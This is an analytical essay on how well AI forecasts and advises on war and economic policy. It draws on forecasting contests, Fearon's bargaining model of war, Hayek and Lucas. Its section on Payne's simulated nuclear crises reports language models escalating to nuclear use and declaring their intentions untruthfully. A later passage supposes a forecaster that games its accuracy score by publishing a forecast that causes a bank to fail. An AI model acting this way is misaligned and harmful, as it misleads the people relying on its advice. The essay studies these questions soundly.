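The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. In July, forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. Hindustan Times reports that a bot won it on 5 September, the first time an AI had won a seasonal Cup, and that other AIs came second and fifth. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, also reports that AIs took the top two places. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

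A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. If the true probability on each of 50 questions were 70%, a forecaster who always said 60% would beat one who correctly said 70% more than a fifth of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is unlikely to be the best forecaster. Preseen came third in spring but did not make the top five in summer. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the scoring rewards being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favors a program that can check the news constantly. The Cup result is therefore much weaker evidence than the matches between teams, although it shows that a hobbyist can now build a very good forecaster. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

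### Elections and prices

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a chance to test the kind of forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two groups' forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote, but includes no AI. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided.

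This is less impressive than 16 separate successes would be, because the superforecasters may have made one good judgement about the national mood that helped them in several states at once. About three-quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they gave the Democrats a better chance than the market did, and the Democrats won.

Statistical models, which turn polls and past results into probabilities, also did well. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that his own model gave the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Polymarket gave them 94.5%, and the least confident forecaster he lists gave 84%. The Democrats won easily, but one result is not enough to show whether 98% was a better estimate than 94.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would allow the human team simple tools like these models,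 so an AI would have to beat people who already have them.

AI may have an advantage in forecasting prices. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bots beat professional forecasters by an average of 3.47 points on questions with numerical answers, though there were only 27 such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's bot also beat every human in a Metaculus finance contest.

A Preseen developer also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This doesn't show that his AI could forecast much better than anyone else, because the return was among the best in Kalshi's history and people hear about such winners more often than about the losers. Alexander suggests that AI can make money without being much more accurate than the best people, because it can search hundreds of markets every week for small mistakes. The earlier example of the 100 contracts works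 the same way. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat the return, because his AI had already taken the easy money available on Kalshi.

The evidence for AI is weaker on American interest rates. Good Judgment describes a test in which the Financial Times used an AI system to forecast the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. The system did as well as the market, but its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters gave a 100% chance to the rate cut of September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but making a habit of this is risky because, compared with 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

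The results are less informative about wars than about elections or prices. Both ForecastBench and Metaculus include questions about armed conflict, but their headline scores mix those questions with others about share prices and temperatures. An AI could match people overall and still be worse at forecasting wars.

### Long horizons

Most of these tests look no more than a few months ahead, because researchers and gamblers don't want to wait years for a result. ForecastBench asks questions up to ten years ahead, but the questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-range ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

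In July, Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. This agreement suggests that the AI systems are competent, in that they reason much as a skilled person would. It is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because all three may have relied on the same past failures of vaccine research and could be wrong together.

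Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove everything an AI knows about modern events and have it forecast those events. They could then score long-range forecasts immediately, because the outcomes are already known. The one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts that the article mentions was of human forecasters.

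### Unprecedented events

Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and then adjust for what is different this time. This method helps little when nothing similar has happened. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment thinks people will therefore still have a role when data is scarce and conditions are changing, because machines "are backward looking by definition".

People and AI systems both learn from the past, and the progress of AI has surprised both. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. Some experts reply that these misses may all be the same error, because if AI improves faster than expected, it beats the forecasts on every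 test at once, just as a national swing affects many Senate races. Others think the usual forecasting method is wrong for AI progress, and that arguments from first principles have done better.

Alexander continued to support a proposed treaty to slow down AI after two AI systems gave it a 1–2% chance, arguing that they had not proved good at answering such questions. The same doubt applies to the war case if the neighbour has a new weapon or a new kind of government, because even a system with an excellent record on ordinary wars could have no record on wars of that kind.

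### Policies nobody adopts

A government needs conditional forecasts, which are estimates of what would happen if it chose a particular option. The system's estimates for fighting on and for signing the ceasefire are examples. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The AI did not seem to fully understand the questions. A year later, experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

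Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effect. For example, a forecast that more homes will be built if rent caps end could be correct even if builders would have built those homes anyway. To find the policy's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases where everything else that matters was the same.

AI can work through far more combinations of conditions than people can. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the country is at war, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many to put to a human team but which an AI system can easily handle. At least one company already offers something similar, though no study has checked how well it works. The forecaster also has to choose the right factors, because the others won't make up for leaving out the most important one. Some forecasts also change the outcome when people hear them, and a list of earlier conditions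 can't capture that effect.

To test whether AI can estimate the effects of decisions, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times from the same point, then compare the outcomes and score the AI's estimate of the difference. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but sees no obvious reason why AI should lose more accuracy there when it moves from ordinary forecasts to causal ones. One possible reason is that Freeciv has the same rules every time, so an AI that has learned them can work out the effects of a decision it has never seen anyone make. In the war case, there are no such rules to settle what the neighbour would do with a ceasefire, and the generals and the system give different answers.

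## Judging whether and how to fight a war

Better forecasts would not prevent every war, because countries don't fight only out of ignorance. The retired generals distrust the ceasefire because they expect the neighbour to break it, and a neighbour that plans to do so is not making an analytical mistake. So what a superintelligence could add to decisions about war depends on why wars happen.

### Why countries fight when a deal would be cheaper

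However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same terms at the start and save the cost of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fail to do this. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two countries, A and B, that dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both prefer a peaceful deal that gives A a share x if

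p − a < x < p + b

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would do 0.1 of damage to A and 0.15 to B. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to fighting. That range is 0.25 wide, which equals the total damage from the war.

The model assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can divide it, because one side can pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France, or they can trade one issue for another. He admits that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory. A citizen who believes that a state must never hand its people to an occupier would reject the second assumption, and that disagreement is about values.

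### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Now suppose A's generals believe they have a 0.9 chance of winning. A will demand at least 0.8. B still thinks A's chance is 0.6 and will give up no more than 0.75, so no deal exists. In general, no deal exists when A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the total cost of the war.

If both governments trusted a system that put A's chance of winning at 0.6, they could again agree to any deal between 0.5 and 0.75. A wouldn't have to defer to the system completely. If its generals lowered their estimate from 0.9 to 0.8, they would demand at least 0.7, and the two countries could settle on anything between 0.7 and 0.75.

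The shared estimate doesn't have to be right to prevent a war. If both sides wrongly believed that A's chance of winning was 0.8, they could agree on any share for A between 0.7 and 0.95 and avoid fighting. But B might give up 0.95 when it should have fought rather than give up more than 0.75. A biased system that both sides trusted could therefore lead one side to cede territory to the other without a war.

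A system that only one side trusts could cause a war. Suppose the generals of both countries put A's chance of winning at 0.3, and both countries would accept a deal that gives A between 0.2 and 0.45 of what is in dispute. A then buys a superintelligent adviser, which correctly estimates the chance at 0.6. A now demands at least 0.5, but B doesn't trust the adviser and still offers at most 0.45, so they fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* warns of a similar problem in a possible conflict between AI systems and people, who may reach different estimates because they analyse information differently. Two countries with different advisers would have the same problem.

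Fearon says such disagreements can arise because leaders are carried away by national pride, because their analysts struggle with a complicated problem, or because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Only the last reason can make fully rational leaders disagree, since rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But Fearon suspects that the limits of human analysis may matter more in practice. If secret information were often the main cause, leaders whose enemy refused to back down should conclude that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knows of no clear case in which leaders did so.

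That is a reason to hope a superintelligence would reduce the number of wars, because it could correct analytical mistakes without learning anyone's secrets.

### Secrets and bluffs

Russia's leaders were confident of beating Japan in 1904, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders knew Russia's weaknesses clearly from their spies, and they knew how much their own army had improved. They would have accepted a compromise, but they could not talk the Russians out of their confidence, because Russia would not have believed claims about the quality of Japan's army and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

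A superintelligent adviser in St Petersburg might have judged Japan's strength better than the Tsar's generals did. According to Fearon, the British, who had recently become Japan's allies, knew its strength much better than other Europeans did, so an outsider could get the information. It is unclear whether Russia could have pieced it together without an ally's access.

Countries also keep secret how much a war would hurt them. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. A knows that it would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 0.1 by fighting, but it knows only that B would lose somewhere between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. If A demands 0.6, B always gives in. If A demands 0.7, B gives in two times out of three and fights otherwise, which gives A about 0.63 on average, the most it can get from any demand. An adviser who cared only about A's interests would therefore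 be right to recommend a demand with a one-in-three risk of war.

If the adviser could work out B's cost, A could demand exactly as much as B would tolerate, and there would be no war. A would get 0.75 on average, but B would get only 0.25, compared with about 0.32 when A was guessing. B therefore has a good reason to hide its cost from A's adviser.

Suppose instead that both governments agree to give their secrets to a neutral system and accept its estimate. Each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so the system would have to discount what both told it, including anything true. Fearon proves a version of this result for announcements that a state can make without risk or sacrifice. If state A is making a demand of state B, B will say whatever leads A to demand least, so A learns nothing useful from what B says. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that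 Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who had expected some bluster from St Petersburg.

A neutral system could solve part of this problem by keeping each side's secrets and publishing only the probability of victory. Japan could then have shown its strength without exposing its plan. A superintelligence might also need less help from the two governments if it could estimate an army's strength from satellite pictures, rail traffic and other evidence that is hard to fake. Both governments would still have a reason to fake whatever evidence they could.

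### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two countries can agree on every probability and still fight, because one of them can't trust the other to keep to a deal.

In the first example, A would win with probability 0.6. Suppose that peace would allow A to rearm until its chance was 0.9. A could then demand the whole prize, since B would lose more by fighting than by giving in. B can get 0.25 by fighting now, so it should do so unless it values the short period before A rearms very highly. A might sincerely prefer to promise B a fair share for ever, but no court or police force could make A keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon points out that such preventive wars happen partly because the two sides agree about how their relative power will change. A superintelligence that accurately forecast A's rearmament would therefore make B more likely to attack.

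This is very close to the generals' objection in the war case. They think the neighbour will use the ceasefire to rearm, and ceding the province could strengthen the neighbour further if the province contains factories or high ground. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

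Commitment problems may also be the more likely explanation for a war that has lasted three years. By then, each army has seen much of what the other can do, so they have fewer secrets left to disagree about. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are also commitment problems rather than a separate explanation for war.

An adviser can look for terms that depend less on trusting the neighbour. In Fearon's account, the rising side can give up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He also notes that disputed land leads to war in this way only if the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the military balance. In the war case, a good adviser might therefore suggest handing over land in stages, or keeping troops out of the most valuable part of the province. A superintelligence could probably help most here, because people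 may never have thought of the best terms. The generals could reasonably ask whether the system's 70% figure assumes such terms or only a signed agreement.

There is also a limit to how well anyone could predict a particular war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Part of the reasoning resembles the argument about share prices. If a leader could tell that a demand would start a war he didn't want, he would usually demand less, so the wars that still happen tend to be ones he didn't expect. A superintelligence might foresee some of them, but if it told the leader, he could change his demand and make the forecast wrong.

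### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known recent evidence on how AI behaves in a conflict is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

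On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced what it would do, truthfully or not, and then chose its action. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 by how far it escalated the conflict, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

He reports that nuclear weapons were used on the battlefield in 95% of games, and that 76% of games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack, such as one on major cities. The next table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

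| Model | Battlefield use or higher (450+) | Strategic threat or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent more cautious. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after an action at any nuclear level. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

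Some of the escalation was unintended. Whenever a model chose an action at a nuclear level, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The program told only that model about the accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. Payne reports this in his main text, but some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

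The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne includes these accidents in his totals for the models' behaviour. That criticism is fair, because anyone who reads only the table would think GPT-5.2 was the most willing to destroy the world, when it never chose to.

The 95% figure has a similar weakness. Payne seems to count any action numbered 450 or higher as battlefield use, which would include a threat to bomb cities, numbered 850, even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon. He mentions three cases in which players made strategic threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Some of the 20 games behind the figure may therefore have involved only threats.

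### What the games reward

The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, the player who chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a player with a five-point lead won the game. Threats against cities earned little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A model could win by launching an all-out attack if its opponent didn't do the same on that turn.

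The instructions for one scenario also told both leaders that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne described one of the leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model's boasts about its unpredictability may only have reflected that description.

Payne responds to this sort of criticism by noting that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that the differences between models come from the models. It doesn't explain why all three used nuclear weapons so often, which may be largely due to the rules. No people played these games, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

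More recent work suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between AI players leading two nuclear powers with a bitter border dispute. They had expected escalation because of Payne's results and earlier ones, but in their first game the two countries carried out only nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. One game isn't enough to refute the results of 21, and League and Dawson conclude that nobody knows yet where AI escalation comes from.

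### From playing a leader to advising one

Two studies from 2024 raised the same worry about older models. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and that Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices in that crisis also depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

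However, a model that is more aggressive than the experts may still be right, because the experts could be too timid and nobody can check which choice would have worked better in an invented crisis. In a game, the model also plays a leader who wants to win, while an adviser has to tell a government what its options would lead to. A model could play a reckless leader convincingly and still warn a real minister against acting that way.

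Games are better evidence about a model's advice when they show its answer changing for a bad reason. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of its eight games against other models. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. If it is, a minister who mentioned that the cabinet had to decide by Friday might get much more warlike advice than one who didn't. That would be a serious fault even if nobody knew which advice was correct.

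The models also forecast each other's moves, and some of their errors were predictable. On Payne's scale, GPT-5.2's opponents were on average 43 points more aggressive than it forecast, and Gemini's were 55 points less aggressive than it forecast. Claude's average error was close to zero. A person who had watched a few games could have improved GPT-5.2's forecasts just by expecting more aggression, so GPT-5.2 was not epistemically efficient even in this limited game.

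All three models are now well behind the best available, and none was close to superintelligence, so the results can't show how a superintelligence would advise a government. They show that a model can reason fluently about strategy and still judge badly. In one game, Claude wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still forecast nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won the game.

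### The Soviet computer that measured the balance of power

Governments were using computers to judge the risk of war long before language models existed. In the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack", to help warn of such an attack by the United States. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in a 1990 report that the government declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a single figure for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet analysts considered their country safe at 60 or above. By 1984, the figure had fallen to about 45.

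No American attack was coming. The figure may have been a fair estimate of Soviet decline, but it could not show that the United States wanted to attack a weaker rival. The model's users assumed this themselves, and the precise number made their fear seem to be based on measurement.

The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of preparations for war, such as government offices with their lights on late at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said his colleagues didn't believe the alarming reports they sent to Moscow, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. More computing power would not have corrected these reports. A superintelligence might have noticed that they were worthless, but only if it knew why the officers had sent them.

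### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

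Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that were independent of the satellites, although he also spoke of a gut feeling and people often describe his decision as a victory for human instinct. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to hit back. He knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Soviet ground radar showed no missiles, though this was weak evidence in the first few minutes because radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

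Some invented figures show how strong these grounds were. Suppose that in such a tense year the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 1,000, that only one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the new system gave a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. The chance of a real five-missile attack that night was then 1 in 100,000, so the alarm was 100 times more likely to be false than real. Petrov could not have known such figures exactly, and he later said that he had been far from certain. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 for a real attack to be the more likely explanation.

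Petrov's case gives only limited support to overruling a superintelligence. The satellite system detected what looked like a launch, but it didn't assess how likely anyone was to start a nuclear war with five missiles. A superintelligence would do that, and it would also compare the alarm with the radar. A person with only the same information would have no obvious advantage over it. Petrov's case better supports giving the person on duty sources of information that don't pass through the machine.

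### Who decides on nuclear use

The American and Chinese governments have both said that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former American officials, explain these commitments in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year.

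China's position comes from a simpler statement about keeping human control over nuclear use, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made when they met in 2024. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Vaddi would not call this an agreement, though he thinks it shows that they have the same intention. The statement includes no way to check how either country uses AI in its forces, and both keep that use secret.

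Neither commitment bans AI from the systems that warn of an attack. McGuire calls the interpretation that they do "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be very useful for early warning but wants the decision to fire to stay with the president. A president could therefore keep full control of the decision while relying on AI for almost everything he knew about the attack. If the same system interpreted the satellite images, the radar and the intelligence reports, the three sources could appear to agree when they all contained the same mistake. The president would still have the authority to reject the warning, but he would lack the independent evidence that Petrov had.

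## Judging economic policy

A superintelligence could read all the economic statistics that governments publish every month, whereas armies hide what they can do. It might therefore judge economic policy better than war, but economists have three reasons to doubt that intelligence would be enough. Millions of people each hold a little of what an adviser needs to know, people change their behaviour when policy changes, and there is only one economic history to learn from.

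### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The point about scattered knowledge comes from a long dispute over whether a government could plan a whole economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises how it began. Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories and raw materials would have no market prices for them, so it could not tell which way of making something wasted the least. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when there was a shortage and lowering them when there was a surplus.

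Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought both sides had misunderstood the problem. Finding the best plan would be a matter of mathematics if a planner had all the facts, but nobody does. A shipper knows which ships are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which flats are about to become free. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without knowing why.

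Some of this knowledge exists only because people trade. A landlord may not know what rent would persuade her to turn her attic into a flat until a tenant makes her an offer. A survey could not find the figure, because she has never had to work it out. In the economic case, the cap hides such information. The rent on a capped flat doesn't show what anyone would pay for it without the cap, and the cap probably affects rents in the uncapped half of the city's rented homes too.

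*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's claim that useful knowledge is scattered and often changes too fast to centralise from his conclusion that decisions should therefore stay with the people who have it. The conclusion is a strong objection to a system that assigns flats to tenants, but not to one that advises the council to end a price control, which Hayek would presumably have welcomed. The claim about knowledge is still a problem for the adviser, because its estimate of 50,000 more rented homes depends on what thousands of owners and builders would do, and many of them don't yet know what they would do.

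### What computers could take over from prices

Part of what prices do is calculation, and computers can do that. The economist Wassily Leontief worked out how to find the total output an economy needs when industries use one another's products. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and households want 95 tonnes of steel. The economy must produce 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal, because mining the coal uses up the other five tonnes of steel. With thousands of industries, the method is the same:

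x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here x lists what each industry produces, d lists what final users want, A records how much of each product every industry uses, and I is the identity matrix. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that finding the best plan within fixed limits also gives a planner a set of numbers that work like prices. Each number is the amount by which one more unit of a scarce input would improve the plan's result. Hayek could accept all this and still ask how the planner would get the figures in A and d.

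AI may be able to supply more of them than he imagined. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI changes who should make decisions, because it can turn local know-how that people could not previously write down into something a headquarters can use, and can process far more information at the centre. The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and finds that the early evidence mostly fits. Goldfarb's comment on the paper, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI might centralise power in this way. But large firms still buy and sell at market prices, so their growth doesn't show that an economy could do without such prices.

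Hayek also wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", a phrase that Daron Acemoglu (2023) took up in a column on AI and central planning. In the version Khaleej Times printed, Acemoglu infers that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge. He then raises a problem for Hayek's side, which is that markets may get worse at using scattered knowledge if a few companies control the AI that everyone consults.

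A central computer can also use knowledge that people can't explain if it asks for bids instead of descriptions. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives auctions as a case where information is scattered but one auctioneer does the computing. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a bale of cotton at $500 does best to bid exactly $500. Bidding less might lose her the bale at a price below $500, and it wouldn't reduce what she pays if she wins. Bidding more might make her pay over $500. Asimov's cotton buyers could use bids to reveal what they know about a bale without putting it into words. But a superintelligence that ran such auctions would be using a market, so anyone who defends planning this way gives up part of the case for it.

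Fernández Salguero's own simulation compares a computational planner with markets. Each simulated economy has 150 industries and 140 firms, and the planner receives demand data that contain errors. A single score measures the harm from shortages, inequality, corruption and eight other problems. The planner scored lowest in all ten economies, averaging 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with better trading.

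He warns that this doesn't establish that planning is better, and his reasons are strong. The planner uses the table of what each industry needs from the others, but the market's firms don't. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of industries have no firm, so the market can hardly supply their products. The program is also written to record no violations of people's rights by the planner. The simulation leaves Hayek's question open because it gives the planner much of the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could have.

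### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that records of what people have done can mislead, because people's habits depend on the policy they are used to. This would apply to the system even if the knowledge problem were solved and its records were perfect.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment in a country follows this rule:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

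In a hypothetical country, people have expected 2% inflation for decades. In the few years when inflation happened to reach 4%, unemployment fell from 5% to 4%. A statistician correctly reports this pattern, and the government decides to aim for 4% inflation every year. People soon expect 4%, and unemployment goes back to 5%, so the country has higher inflation and no extra jobs. More records from the earlier decades would only have made the statistician more confident in the pattern, because people expected 2% inflation throughout that period.

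The system could make the same mistake about the rent cap. It may have learned from cities where a national law ended rent caps for good and builders could count on that. In this city, most residents want to keep the cap, and the next council might bring it back. Builders who expect that will build less than builders did in those cities. The council can't guarantee that the cap will stay repealed, just as the neighbour can't guarantee its promise in the ceasefire.

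Economists answered Lucas by trying to model what people want and what limits them, which should change less than their habits. A superintelligence might do this far better. It could also look for signs of what people expect, such as a jump in land prices when the council announces its plan. But it would still need to know how people form expectations, and the evidence about that also comes from past policies. Lucas's critique matters less for changes people have seen many times, such as a quarter-point rise in interest rates.

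### One economic history

Even an adviser who understood people well would have few examples of rare events to check its ideas against. The United States had 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020. Suppose an economist looks for early signs that a recession will be severe. A worthless sign that is right half the time has about a 2% chance of being right for at least 10 of the 12 recessions, so if she tries 100 worthless signs, she should expect about two to do this well. A system that tried a million would find about 240 that were right all 12 times. It could infer that most of its discoveries were luck, but 12 recessions would be too few to show which ones weren't.

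Many forecasters who had only recent decades to draw on failed to predict the inflation of 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) finds that people with experience of earlier inflation, and statistical methods that used older data, did better than those that relied on the calm period that began in the 1980s. Its comparison of older and younger people doesn't control for other differences between them. *Deep-π\** (2026) compares a neural network with professional forecasters between 2021 and 2023. The network's forecasts were much more accurate while inflation was rising, but the professionals were better at anticipating its fall. The 12 quarterly surveys from that period all cover the same rise and fall, so they are more like one test than 12 separate ones.

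Each recession hits some towns and firms harder than others, and a superintelligence could study these differences in every country with records. That would help a lot with questions about households and buildings, but less with questions about whole economies, because countries' recessions are not independent. The crises of 2008 and 2020 hit most of the world at once.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

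An economic forecast can also change what it predicts. If firms hear that inflation will be high, they raise their prices sooner. Two papers showed in 1954 that public forecasts can still be correct despite this effect. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about social events in general, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll may sway voters.

Suppose that publishing an inflation forecast of x% leads to inflation of

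1 + 0.5x

If inflation will be 1% plus half of whatever the central bank forecasts, then a published forecast of 1% leads to inflation of 1.5%, and a forecast of 4% leads to 3%. A forecaster who knows how people react can find the only forecast that comes true, 2%, by solving x = 1 + 0.5x. More generally, a correct forecast always exists if the outcome must lie within fixed limits and a small change in the forecast always causes only a small change in the outcome.

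That second condition can fail. Suppose inflation will be 4% unless the government freezes prices, which would bring it down to 1%, and the government will freeze prices if the published forecast is above 3%. Any forecast up to 3% is then too low, and any above 3% is too high. Even a superintelligent system couldn't publish a correct single figure, although it could still explain the situation to the government in private.

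A forecast about a bank run can make itself true. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers need their money this month whatever happens. If a trusted system forecasts that up to 30% will withdraw, the others stay calm and only the 10% withdraw. If it forecasts more than 30%, everyone rushes to withdraw. Forecasts of 10% and 100% would both come true, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy. If people trust it enough, its choice of forecast partly determines whether the bank survives.

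Rewarding the system for accuracy could make this worse. Suppose that if it publishes a 5% chance of the bank failing, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5%. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, all of it due to the uncertainty of the outcome. If it publishes 100%, the bank is sure to fail and the score is zero, so a system that only minimized its expected score would publish the 100% forecast.

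The rent forecast is probably less dangerous. A builder who hears that many new homes are coming will expect more competition and may build fewer. If the system's forecast of x extra homes led to 70,000 − 0.4x, the only correct forecast would be 50,000, the number it gave the council. The system therefore couldn't choose among several forecasts that would each come true. The council should still ask whether the 50,000 allows for builders' reactions to the forecast.

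### Why tests on past data mislead

Researchers can test an economic adviser by giving it old statistics and asking it to predict what happened next, but the test works only if the adviser hasn't already seen the outcome. They can keep later data away from a simple statistical model, whereas a language model's training data usually includes accounts of what happened.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, its accuracy fell to 40%, which suggests that the 98% mostly reflects memory. The 40% is a very rough measure of its skill, because there can't have been more than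 about eight of those quarters.

Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably prevent a model from recognizing past events. Researchers removed the names, places, dates and numbers from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. Poor forecasts of past events also prove little, since the model may have memorized the outcome and be imitating someone who doesn't know it.

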